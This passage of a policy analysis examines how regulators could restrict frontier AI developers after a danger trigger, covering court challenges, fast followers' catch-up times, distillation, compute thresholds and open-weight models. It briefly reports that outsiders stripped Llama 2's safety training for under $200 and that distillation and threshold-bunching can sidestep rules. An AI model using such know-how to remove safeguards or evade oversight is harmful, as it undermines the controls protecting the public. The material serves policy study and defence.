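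A developer that failed to get a restriction suspended might still win its case after the restriction had expired. US courts normally dismiss a case once a ruling can no longer help the company, but they make an exception for short-lived actions that the government may well repeat. In both the DJI and Hesai cases, the D.C. Circuit went ahead with the case even though the Pentagon had published a newer list. A late win could force a regulator to improve its next order, but it wouldn't make up for the months the developer had lost. US law doesn't generally let a company recover damages from an agency for a mistaken regulatory decision, so Congress would have to provide for compensation separately.

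A standing list of designated developers would avoid much of this problem, because a company could spend 14 months contesting its place on the list before any trigger. But a court must be willing to hear the case. The Hesai ruling depended on the legal consequences of being listed, and the EU court refused to hear Apple's case because the Commission hadn't designated iMessage. A court might also refuse to hear a developer's challenge if the list had no effect until some future trigger. Early challenges would be easier if being listed carried a modest duty from the start, such as quarterly reports on training runs.

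In the TikTok law, Congress sent challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and gave ByteDance 270 days before the ban began, which let the courts finish with two days to spare. An emergency order adding a company to the restriction can't wait that long, but Congress could require the court to rule within 14 days on any request to suspend the order. A company that sued within a week and persuaded the court would then lose at most three weeks of work.

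## Developers that could reach the threshold within months

A *fast follower* is a developer below the danger threshold that could reach it within months, and its *catch-up time* is how long that would take. While a regulator restricts some developers and defends its orders in court, unrestricted developers can keep training. The restriction delays the dangerous capability only until one of them develops it.

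The length of the delay depends on how soon the first unbound developer reaches the threshold. Suppose Company A is restricted and has two domestic rivals that are four and seven months behind, plus a foreign rival that is ten months behind and beyond the regulator's reach. Binding the first domestic rival extends the delay from four months to seven, and binding the second extends it to ten. Binding another domestic company that is 14 months behind would not extend it further, because the foreign rival will reach the threshold first.

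### Estimating catch-up time

A rough estimate needs three numbers. *R* is the compute of the triggering run divided by the compute of the follower's largest run. The follower's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and better training methods multiply the value of each operation by a factor *a*. After *T* years the follower's effective compute has therefore grown by (g × a)^T. It catches up when that growth equals *R*, so

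T = ln(R) / ln(g × a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the triggering run used ten times as much compute, the follower's compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency triples, *T* is ln(10)/ln(12), or 0.93 years. That is about 11 months.

The growth figure is now slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. With *a* still at three, a tenfold gap takes ten months to close. In the table, *a* also ranges across the efficiency estimates described earlier.

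| Assumption | g | a | Catch-up time if R = 3 | If R = 10 | If R = 30 | Largest R closed in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4 | 3 | 5 months | 11 months | 16 months | 3.5 |
| Current values | 5 | 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months | 3.9 |
| Slow growth | 4 | 1.8 | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months | 2.7 |
| Fast growth | 6 | 5.3 | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 5.6 |
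| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 | 3 | 7 months | 14 months | 20 months | 2.7 |
| Compute stops growing | 1 | 3 | 12 months | 25 months | 37 months | 1.7 |

The fifth row uses Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 per year. This rate suits a follower that can't outbid the leaders for chips.

At current values, a regulator that misjudges *R*, thinking a follower is ten times behind when it is five times behind, will overestimate the follower's catch-up time by only about three months. For a 90-day restriction, though, three months could determine whether the company should have been bound.

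A *look-ahead rule* covers every developer likely to reach the threshold within a set period. Rearranging the formula gives a cutoff for *R* of (g × a) raised to the length of the period in years, and the rule covers every developer below it. With the current values, the cutoff is about 2 for 90 days, 3.9 for six months, and 15 for a full year. With the original values, the six-month cutoff is about 3.5.

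In the earlier five-developer example, the triggering run used 3×10^27 FLOP. The second developer is behind by a factor of three and would need about five months to reach that level. The third would need nine months and the fourth 16. A rule covering developers within six months of the threshold would bind only the leader and the second developer. A band extending down to one tenth of the triggering run's compute would also bind the third.

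#### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes smooth growth, but the size of a developer's largest run increases in jumps. If the second developer finished its 10^27 run ten months ago, it may already be most of the way through a run four times as large. A regulator should calculate *R* from runs in progress and firm plans, because completed runs only show how far behind a developer was when it finished them.

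A follower can also exceed the trend by renting computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of its top speed, it could repeat the example's triggering run in 58 days. Few followers could get an entire site of that size, but there is plenty of capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

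The formula was only roughly right about how long DeepSeek would take to match GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released V3.1. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6×10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative, and that V3.1 used 3.6×10^24. At the formula's current values, this 18-fold gap should take 13 months to close. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, so DeepSeek caught up in about eight months.

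The formula does worse on a comparison from earlier in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI used about 3.5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1. Under the formula, that ratio implies that DeepSeek was 20 months behind. But R1 came out a month before Grok 3, and both models scored about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In both cases, the follower caught up sooner than its compute suggested. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they are a good reason not to exempt a company from testing just because its calculated catch-up time is long.

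### How far behind followers have been

Measured lags avoid some of these problems because they reflect whatever helped the follower, including methods and data it took from others. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese developers. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on Epoch AI's index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. AI Futures Project puts the current lead at roughly four to eight months, and CAISI estimates a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4.

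The lag also depends on the skill. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tests as American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The institute warns that this doesn't predict how soon other developers will match the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trigger would probably follow such a jump, so past lags may understate how long other developers would then take to catch up.

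Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, Axios reported. Kimi K3 then placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad public ranking of text answers, but it was far behind in the government hacking tests described earlier. A regulator who used the public ranking to apply a cyber trigger would have wrongly concluded that Moonshot was almost level with the leaders.

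These lags are measured between public releases, but the model that crosses the threshold may be one that nobody outside the company has used. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If a model crosses the threshold two months before its planned release, a follower whose releases lag by seven months is nine months from matching it, provided the follower uses its own model internally for no longer than usual before release.

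#### When the leaders stop

Followers progress partly by borrowing from leaders, so restricting the leaders slows the followers too. AI Futures Project estimates that China, which is four to eight months behind the US, would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. The group expects the slowdown because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models' outputs and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The estimate implies that Chinese developers would advance at one third to two thirds of their current speed.

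That year is a judgment, because nobody has seen the leaders stop. The estimate also assumes that China doesn't steal the finished model. AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, and theft would cut the catch-up time to however long it takes to copy the files and find enough chips to run them. The group argues that a slowdown could even lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to improve their security.

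If a year is about right, it also limits how many domestic companies are worth binding. At current values, a company would have to be within a factor of 15 of the triggering run to reach the threshold first. If the true figure is eight months, the factor is about six.

A follower need not be a large company. CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one of the two Chinese models in the British hacking study, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of California's revenue cutoff for a large developer. Any restriction that used this cutoff would not bind an American company with the same revenue and model.

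### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large set of questions or tasks, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to produce the good ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters and doesn't have to discover for itself how to produce such answers.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes several cases. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They built 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to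 write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller models on it. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.

Distillation like this adds very little to a compute count. If the 10,750 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 2×10^19 FLOP, roughly a four-millionth of the 10^26 line. In the catch-up formula, distillation raises *a* for as long as the follower has a better model to learn from. It may partly explain why DeepSeek matched GPT-5 five months sooner than the formula predicted.

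Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation also can't reproduce a leading model's full range of abilities. The Decoder suspects that distillation explains Kimi K3's poor hacking results, which would fit that limit.

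The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Z.ai missed the planned release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also requires licenses intended to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

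The evidence comes from anonymous sources, and because the two measures overlap, the effects of distillation and chips can't be separated. Still, the evidence suggests that a government can lengthen a follower's catch-up time without binding the follower. At current values, halving *g* from 5 to 2.5 adds more than three months to the time needed to close a tenfold gap. Z.ai's response is a reason not to count on this delay. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs like models three or four times its size.

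Under AI Futures Project's simplest pause, frontier companies would keep selling access to existing models, and some of the buyers could be trailing developers collecting training data. A regulator that ordered such a pause would therefore want to stop companies from selling access to the model that triggered it.

#### Laws that cover distilled models

New York's original RAISE Act treated a model made by "knowledge distillation" as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million and the model it was distilled from had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The clause may not have survived the amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53, which has no such clause. The July FRONTIER Act's clause on models trained on a named model's outputs might not bind an unrelated company.

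The New York clause would not have covered a small company that spent $6 million copying a frontier model, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It would also have missed the Shanghai project, which cost much less. A trigger-based law could drop both cost conditions and instead cover developers that had trained on a substantial number of the triggering model's outputs. It would have to cover only those that collected the outputs deliberately, because AI-written text is all over the internet and almost every new model is trained on some of it by accident. The best evidence of deliberate collection would be records from the triggering model's developer showing who had sent unusual numbers of queries.

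Those records are useful only if someone collects them. Anthropic's framework proposes channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other. Distillation isn't generally illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict training competing models on their outputs. A report of heavy querying would be a reason to test the suspected company's model promptly, but it would prove little about what that model could do.

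### Tools for reaching followers early

SB 53, like the July FRONTIER Act, covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. SB 53 also counts the computing the developer intends to use, so a company that starts a run planned for 2×10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day.

How much warning this gives depends on the length of the run. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A regulator could have most of a year's notice of the longest runs. But a company with a large enough cluster could start a run the day after the trigger and finish it before a 90-day restriction ends. A company may also plan a run of 8×10^25 operations, like the early results and decide to extend it past 10^26. The law should cover the company from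 the moment it makes that decision.

Advance notice of large training runs would partly close that gap. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to begin within six months. The proposal rested on President Biden's executive order on AI and never became final. It could still serve as an already drafted advance-notice rule, and the burden would be small for companies that already budget their computing a year ahead. The EU's rule gives much less notice in practice, because the two-week period for notifying regulators begins only when a developer knows that it will cross the EU's threshold.

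The same proposal covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size needs 29 days to complete 10^26 operations. Cluster reports show what a company could do, regardless of its stated plans, and a building full of chips is difficult to hide. But companies often train on clusters they don't own, so cloud providers would also have to report which customers had reserved enough capacity for a run near the cutoff.

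#### Lighter duties for likely entrants

Article 17(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper if it doesn't yet have an "entrenched and durable position" but will foreseeably have one in the near future. The Commission can then impose only duties from a short list, such as letting users take their data elsewhere and letting businesses offer better prices on other sites. Each duty must be appropriate and necessary to prevent the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. The Commission does not appear to have used this power.

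The provision allows regulation based on a forecast but limits what the regulator may do in that case. An equivalent rule for AI could require a fast follower to report planned training runs, secure its models against theft and give government testers access, while leaving it free to train. The European procedure is too slow to copy because it requires a market investigation with a target of 12 months, and a follower ten months behind would have reached the threshold by then.

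#### A hold instead of a stop

A regulator could also let a follower keep working at its current level, for example by barring it from any training run larger than its biggest so far. In the formula, this sets *g* to 1. A company four times behind the triggering run would normally catch up in six months, but under this limit it would need 15, because only its efficiency would improve. It could still sell its products, fine-tune its models within the limit and do research.

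Another version would limit capability directly. The follower could train any model, but would have to test it every few weeks and stop training if the score came within a set distance of the danger threshold. After a biology trigger, this limit would barely affect Company C, whose training data contains little biology. However, a model's abilities can jump between tests, and the limit can't start until the tests exist, whereas a compute limit can start the same day.

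Neither version freezes a company completely. AI Futures Project points out that companies under a pause might stockpile AI-generated training data for later, and that researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A follower under a hold could do both, then advance quickly when the hold ended. The group proposes that paused companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from others or train on their customers' data, and a hold would need similar terms.

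Fist and Khan would instead identify the specific research activities that pose severe risks and encourage companies to move people and computing from those activities into safety work and applied tools. If the trigger were automated AI research, a follower could keep its training budget but not delegate its research to its own models. This approach is attractive for followers because it restricts them least, but Fist and Khan acknowledge that they haven't settled which activities to restrict.

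### Acting on a forecast

The obvious objection to restricting these developers is that it penalizes them for something they haven't done and may never do. Plans can fail, funding can run out, and a training run can produce a disappointing model. The timing is also uncertain. In the table above, the same tenfold gap takes eight to 14 months to close under ordinary assumptions, and the comparison of Grok 3 with R1 shows that the estimate for a single company can be wrong by more than a year. Followers also compete with the leaders, so a rule that restrains followers whenever they get close protects the leaders from competition.

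Competition authorities also act on forecasts when they block a merger because of what the merged company would probably do. But they examine that one merger in detail, using the companies' own documents. An order based only on an industry growth rate would be much weaker, and it would probably fail under the July FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary must find that the developer's own activity presents an imminent risk. A signed contract for enough computing to repeat the triggering run, together with recent test scores, is evidence about the developer itself.

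The cost of a wrong forecast depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a rule covers ten companies forecast to reach the threshold within six months, but only two would have done so. If a 90-day stop costs each company $30 million, the other eight lose $240 million in total. If the rule instead requires notice and testing at $500,000 per company, they lose $4 million, and the tests help identify the two. Forecasts are good enough to justify reports and tests, and a short hold where a company's own plans would take it past the triggering run, but a full stop should wait for a test result.

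### Staying just below a line

Any cutoff gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, a behavior economists call *bunching*. Some French labor rules apply to firms with 50 or more employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees.

An AI developer planning a training run slightly above a compute line loses little by bunching, or shrinking the run to stay just below the line. At current growth rates, cutting a run by 10% sets a company back about two weeks. Cutting it by half means a delay of three months, and cutting it by 90% means ten months. A company planning a run of 1.1×10^26 will therefore be tempted to stay under a 10^26 line, but a leader planning 3×10^27 won't. The companies that bunch will mostly be followers, the group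 a look-ahead rule is meant to reach.

Bunching, where developers stop just below the threshold, is what the law is meant to achieve if the threshold marks the point where danger begins. It becomes a problem when developers make up the lost capability in ways that don't count toward the threshold, such as distillation or longer reasoning at run time. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a trailing developer that trains a model with 9.9×10^25 operations and also uses a stronger model's answers may be more dangerous than one that uses 1.1×10^26 operations without those answers.

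A look-ahead rule sets a lower threshold, but companies can still try to stay under it. If a six-month rule covers training runs larger than a quarter of the triggering run, some companies will aim for slightly less than a quarter. They won't know where that threshold is, because nobody can know the size of the triggering run before the trigger occurs. This uncertainty discourages companies from clustering just below the threshold, but it also makes planning harder for companies that aren't trying to avoid the rules. A company could instead report that its next big run is seven months away and then start early, so the law would need to treat a large reservation of chips as evidence of a planned run.

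Graduated duties further weaken the incentive to stay below a line, because few companies will shrink a model if crossing the line means only a quarterly report. Random tests of developers just below each line would reduce the advantage of stopping there, particularly if a high score brought a company under the same duties as its larger rivals.

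## Open-weight models already in circulation

Some fast followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. An order can stop these companies from training their next models, but it does not affect copies that other people already hold. A regulator therefore has to decide which other parties to bind, and whether restricting the remaining developers still achieves anything.

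### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's weights are numbers stored in files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit home connection could download it in a little over two hours. The model can then run with no connection to its developer, who can't switch it off, see what people ask it or force an update.

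In early 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA language model. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating.

A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can still withdraw a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, the directive could have stopped little beyond new downloads from the company's own site.

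### Whom an order could still reach

The original developer is usually the easiest party to find. An order could require it to take down its own download page, close its hosted version, cancel the next release and stop publishing upgrades. The order could also require the developer to explain what the model can do, so that defenders of likely targets can prepare. Cancelling the model's license would achieve little, because criminals ignore licenses and many open models use Apache 2.0, which grants permanent and irrevocable rights.

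The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a named model, but they would not normally bind a third party who had already downloaded the model. If the developer is in China, an American order may not bind even the developer in practice.

An order could also apply to the sites that host models. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known one, and Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart called ModelScope. The order could require a site to remove the named model, block new uploads of it and keep its download records. The TikTok law put a similar duty on app stores.

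A site can recognize an exact copy of a model by a digital fingerprint that software calculates from the file. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and people routinely publish compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions of popular models. To find these, the site would have to rely on honest labels or test each upload. Even a perfect search would leave the copies on private computers, file-sharing networks and foreign sites. Removal would reduce a danger from many casual users more than one from a few determined people.

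Ordering a hosting site to remove model weights may also restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way. An order that names particular files and is quickly reviewed by a judge would be easier to defend than a general power to remove dangerous models from websites.

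Some cloud providers run open models for their customers. Epoch AI's records show that it tested two Chinese models through American companies, using Fireworks for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Together for Z.ai's GLM-4.7. A regulator could order such companies to withdraw a Chinese model, or to filter and monitor its use, even though the model's developer is outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

Other providers rent out chips, and their customers load whatever software they like. An order could require these providers to verify customers' identities and report very large reservations. But running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $16 an hour to rent at the hourly rate of $2 per chip assumed earlier. The provider couldn't distinguish a customer running the model from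 thousands of others without inspecting what its customers run.

A few people with a dangerous model may not need a cloud provider for long. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Controls on cloud providers are more useful when the dangerous use requires a lot of computing, as automated AI research does.

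Firms that fine-tune an open model are the last group. A regulator could require them to register a modified version, test it, keep its safeguards in place and not publish it. This would work reasonably well for companies with products and reputations, but not for an anonymous person who modifies a model at home.

Many established American companies now fall into this group or use the models as they are. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customize. The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to bar the models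 from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

Their report also warns that removing the models later would take years. If so, an order to stop using one immediately could shut down a product for an entire 90-day restriction. Most of that harm would serve no purpose, because a food-delivery company that uses a model to answer customers isn't using its ability to find software flaws. An order should instead forbid the dangerous use and the publication of any version that is better at it.

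### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how close open models are to the danger threshold. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes the usual way to measure their lag behind closed models, which is to count the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same index.

Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times. Its 2024 report *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, compared scores on individual benchmarks and is the source of the table's first row. The October 2025 and May 2026 rows use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure described earlier.

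| Published | What Epoch AI measured | Lag | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Several separate benchmarks | 5 to 22 months | Not applicable |
| October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average | 7 |
| May 2026 | General index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | 8 |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Not applicable |
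| October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Not given |

Open models were much closer to the frontier in 2025 than in the earlier comparison, although the change in method makes the size of the improvement uncertain. Mantell and Stewart reported that the gap then widened by one month between October 2025 and May 2026, but that change is too small to establish a trend. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an Epoch AI uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That range includes the 158.2 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

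Averages also hide differences between models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before Kimi K2.6 appeared, so on the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap in the May estimate seem to disagree. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points represents about seven months of progress. The figures differ partly because the lag is measured from the closed model that an open one has matched, while the gap is measured from the best closed model now available.

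In an example from June 2026, yaroslavvb found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, matching a version of GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. If Fable 5 had been the model that crossed a danger threshold, the 3.4-month figure would have been little help to a regulator in predicting how soon an open model would cross it too. When a sudden jump triggers a restriction, the gap in points is the better starting place for that prediction.

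In the newest estimate for hacking, from October, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model on its cyber index. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the published fix shows where the flaw is. An open model can therefore pose a serious danger even if it hasn't crossed a threshold defined by the ability to find unknown flaws.

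More capable open models have followed, and not all are Chinese. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative to the Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

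These results don't measure the lag in months, and one company's coding test is weak evidence about hacking or biology. But the results do affect which developers a restriction could bind. Amazon would have to obey an American order to stop developing Ergo's successor, while Moonshot could ignore one.

A compute test would have missed many earlier open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4×10^24 and 6×10^24 FLOP to train. All four are below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below the American threshold of 10^26. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the general index, less than two points behind GPT-5, which used more than ten times as much training compute.

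### What outsiders can add to a released model

A test on release day measures what a model can do at that point. Outsiders can then improve the model by training it on more examples, giving it tools such as a web browser, writing software that lets it work in steps, or having it try many answers and pick the best.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues reviewed published results for techniques like these and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvements. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

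At the current growth rates used in the catch-up formula, a fivefold gain equals about seven months of progress, roughly the present lag in hacking. An outsider can't necessarily close the gap by adding one technique, because closed developers use the same methods, the gains don't simply add up, and a technique that helps with mathematics may do nothing for biology. But a regulator that tests an open model exactly as its developer published it will probably underestimate what people can do with it a year later.

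DeepSeek's R1 shows how large the improvement can be. The company made R1 by further training the base version of V3, whose weights it had already published. On a 2024 mathematics competition, V3 solved 39% of the problems and R1 solved 80%. According to DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the extra work took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had taken. DeepSeek had unusual expertise, but any group with similar skill could have started from the same public files.

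Outsiders can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A regulator can therefore put very little weight on an open-weight model's refusal of harmful requests when assessing how dangerous it is.

#### Testing for the worst case

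Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open models and with OpenAI's closed ones.

Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

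The design suits a release decision much better than an ordinary test does, because OpenAI has better training tools than most attackers. But the company was judging its own product, and the worst case in August 2025 may not be the worst case now, since training methods and the tools around models have improved. A trigger-based law could require the same kind of study before any open release near the threshold, with government testers checking the work. Repeating the study after release could help warn defenders, but the developer couldn't recall the weights.

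#### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

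The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models originally learned from, and a well-funded group could use much more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was included in the question, and a search tool might supply it in the same way.

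A company like the hypothetical Company C, which removed the relevant biology from its training data, can therefore cite filtering as useful evidence, but not as a guarantee. Filtering will probably work less well for hacking, because the skills used to find software flaws overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Filtering out everything relevant to automated AI research would remove most of what a coding model needs to learn.

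### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the model's original training compute normally becomes the *provider* of the modified version, and so is legally responsible for it. If the model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

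The rule spares companies that make small adjustments, and it is easy to apply. Its weakness is that the cutoff rises with the size of the original model:

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Modification that passes one third | Cost at the chip prices used earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8×10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | 1.9×10^24 | About $3 million |
| 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | About $46 million |
| 10^27 | 3.3×10^26 | About $460 million |

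The more compute went into a released model, the more compute a company can use to modify it before taking on any duties. This is backwards for a trigger-based restriction, because a strong model needs only a small change to cross the danger threshold. A change like the one that produced R1 would use about 5% of the original compute, far below the one-third cutoff for duties. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, that 5% would be 5×10^25 FLOP, more than the whole training run of Llama 3.1 405B.

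A fixed cutoff would avoid this. California's vetoed SB 1047 set one at 3×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model, alongside its $10 million cost condition. But no compute cutoff will cover an attacker who removes safeguards for $200 or a firm that adds better tools without any training. For the capability that triggered the restriction, it would make more sense to bind anyone who publishes or sells a modified version that tests above the threshold, regardless of what the modification cost. Regulators could then use the compute cutoff to decide who must test before publishing.

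### Is a restriction pointless once an open model is close?

If an open model is almost as capable as the model that crossed the threshold, a restriction on closed developers can look pointless. Anyone Company A turns away could download the open model instead and use it without safeguards or monitoring.

Whether this is right depends on *marginal risk*, the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers should judge open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models and existing tools such as web search. Here the comparison is reversed, and a regulator needs to know how much danger Company A's model would add to what the open models already in circulation pose.

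A restriction would add little protection if an open-weight model could already do the dangerous thing, but it could add a great deal if the open model only came close. Kimi K3 ranked near the leading models in public comparisons, but it never ran arbitrary code on the target in the government's test of working exploits. A model that falls just short of that may be of little use to an attacker who needs to run such code.

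The gap also limits how much time a restriction can gain, as it does with any developer the restriction doesn't bind. A 90-day ban on releasing Company A's model gains all 90 days if open models are six months behind, but only one month if they are one month behind. Software makers could use either period to repair flaws. The Firefox result suggests that even a few weeks can matter, since attackers can now exploit a fix before it reaches users.

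The objection becomes strong once an open model has the capability. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, and its customers include people who defend computer networks. Keeping the closed model off the market would deprive defenders of better tools while attackers could still use the open model. A ban on release should therefore lapse, or at least come up for review, when tests show that an open model has crossed the same threshold.

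This reasoning doesn't apply to automated AI research, where the danger comes less from having a capable model than from running huge numbers of copies at once. A person who downloads such a model doesn't get the hundreds of thousands of chips that a leading company can use. Stopping the largest companies from automating their research would therefore still slow the most dangerous use, even if everyone had the weights.

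Open-weight models already in circulation change who a restriction should bind. A company that had never trained a large model could download an open one and run it on 100,000 chips to do AI research. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained, so it might not cover that company. For this danger, a restriction should also bind anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing on automated research, regardless of who trained the model.

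### The SAFE AI Act and open publishing

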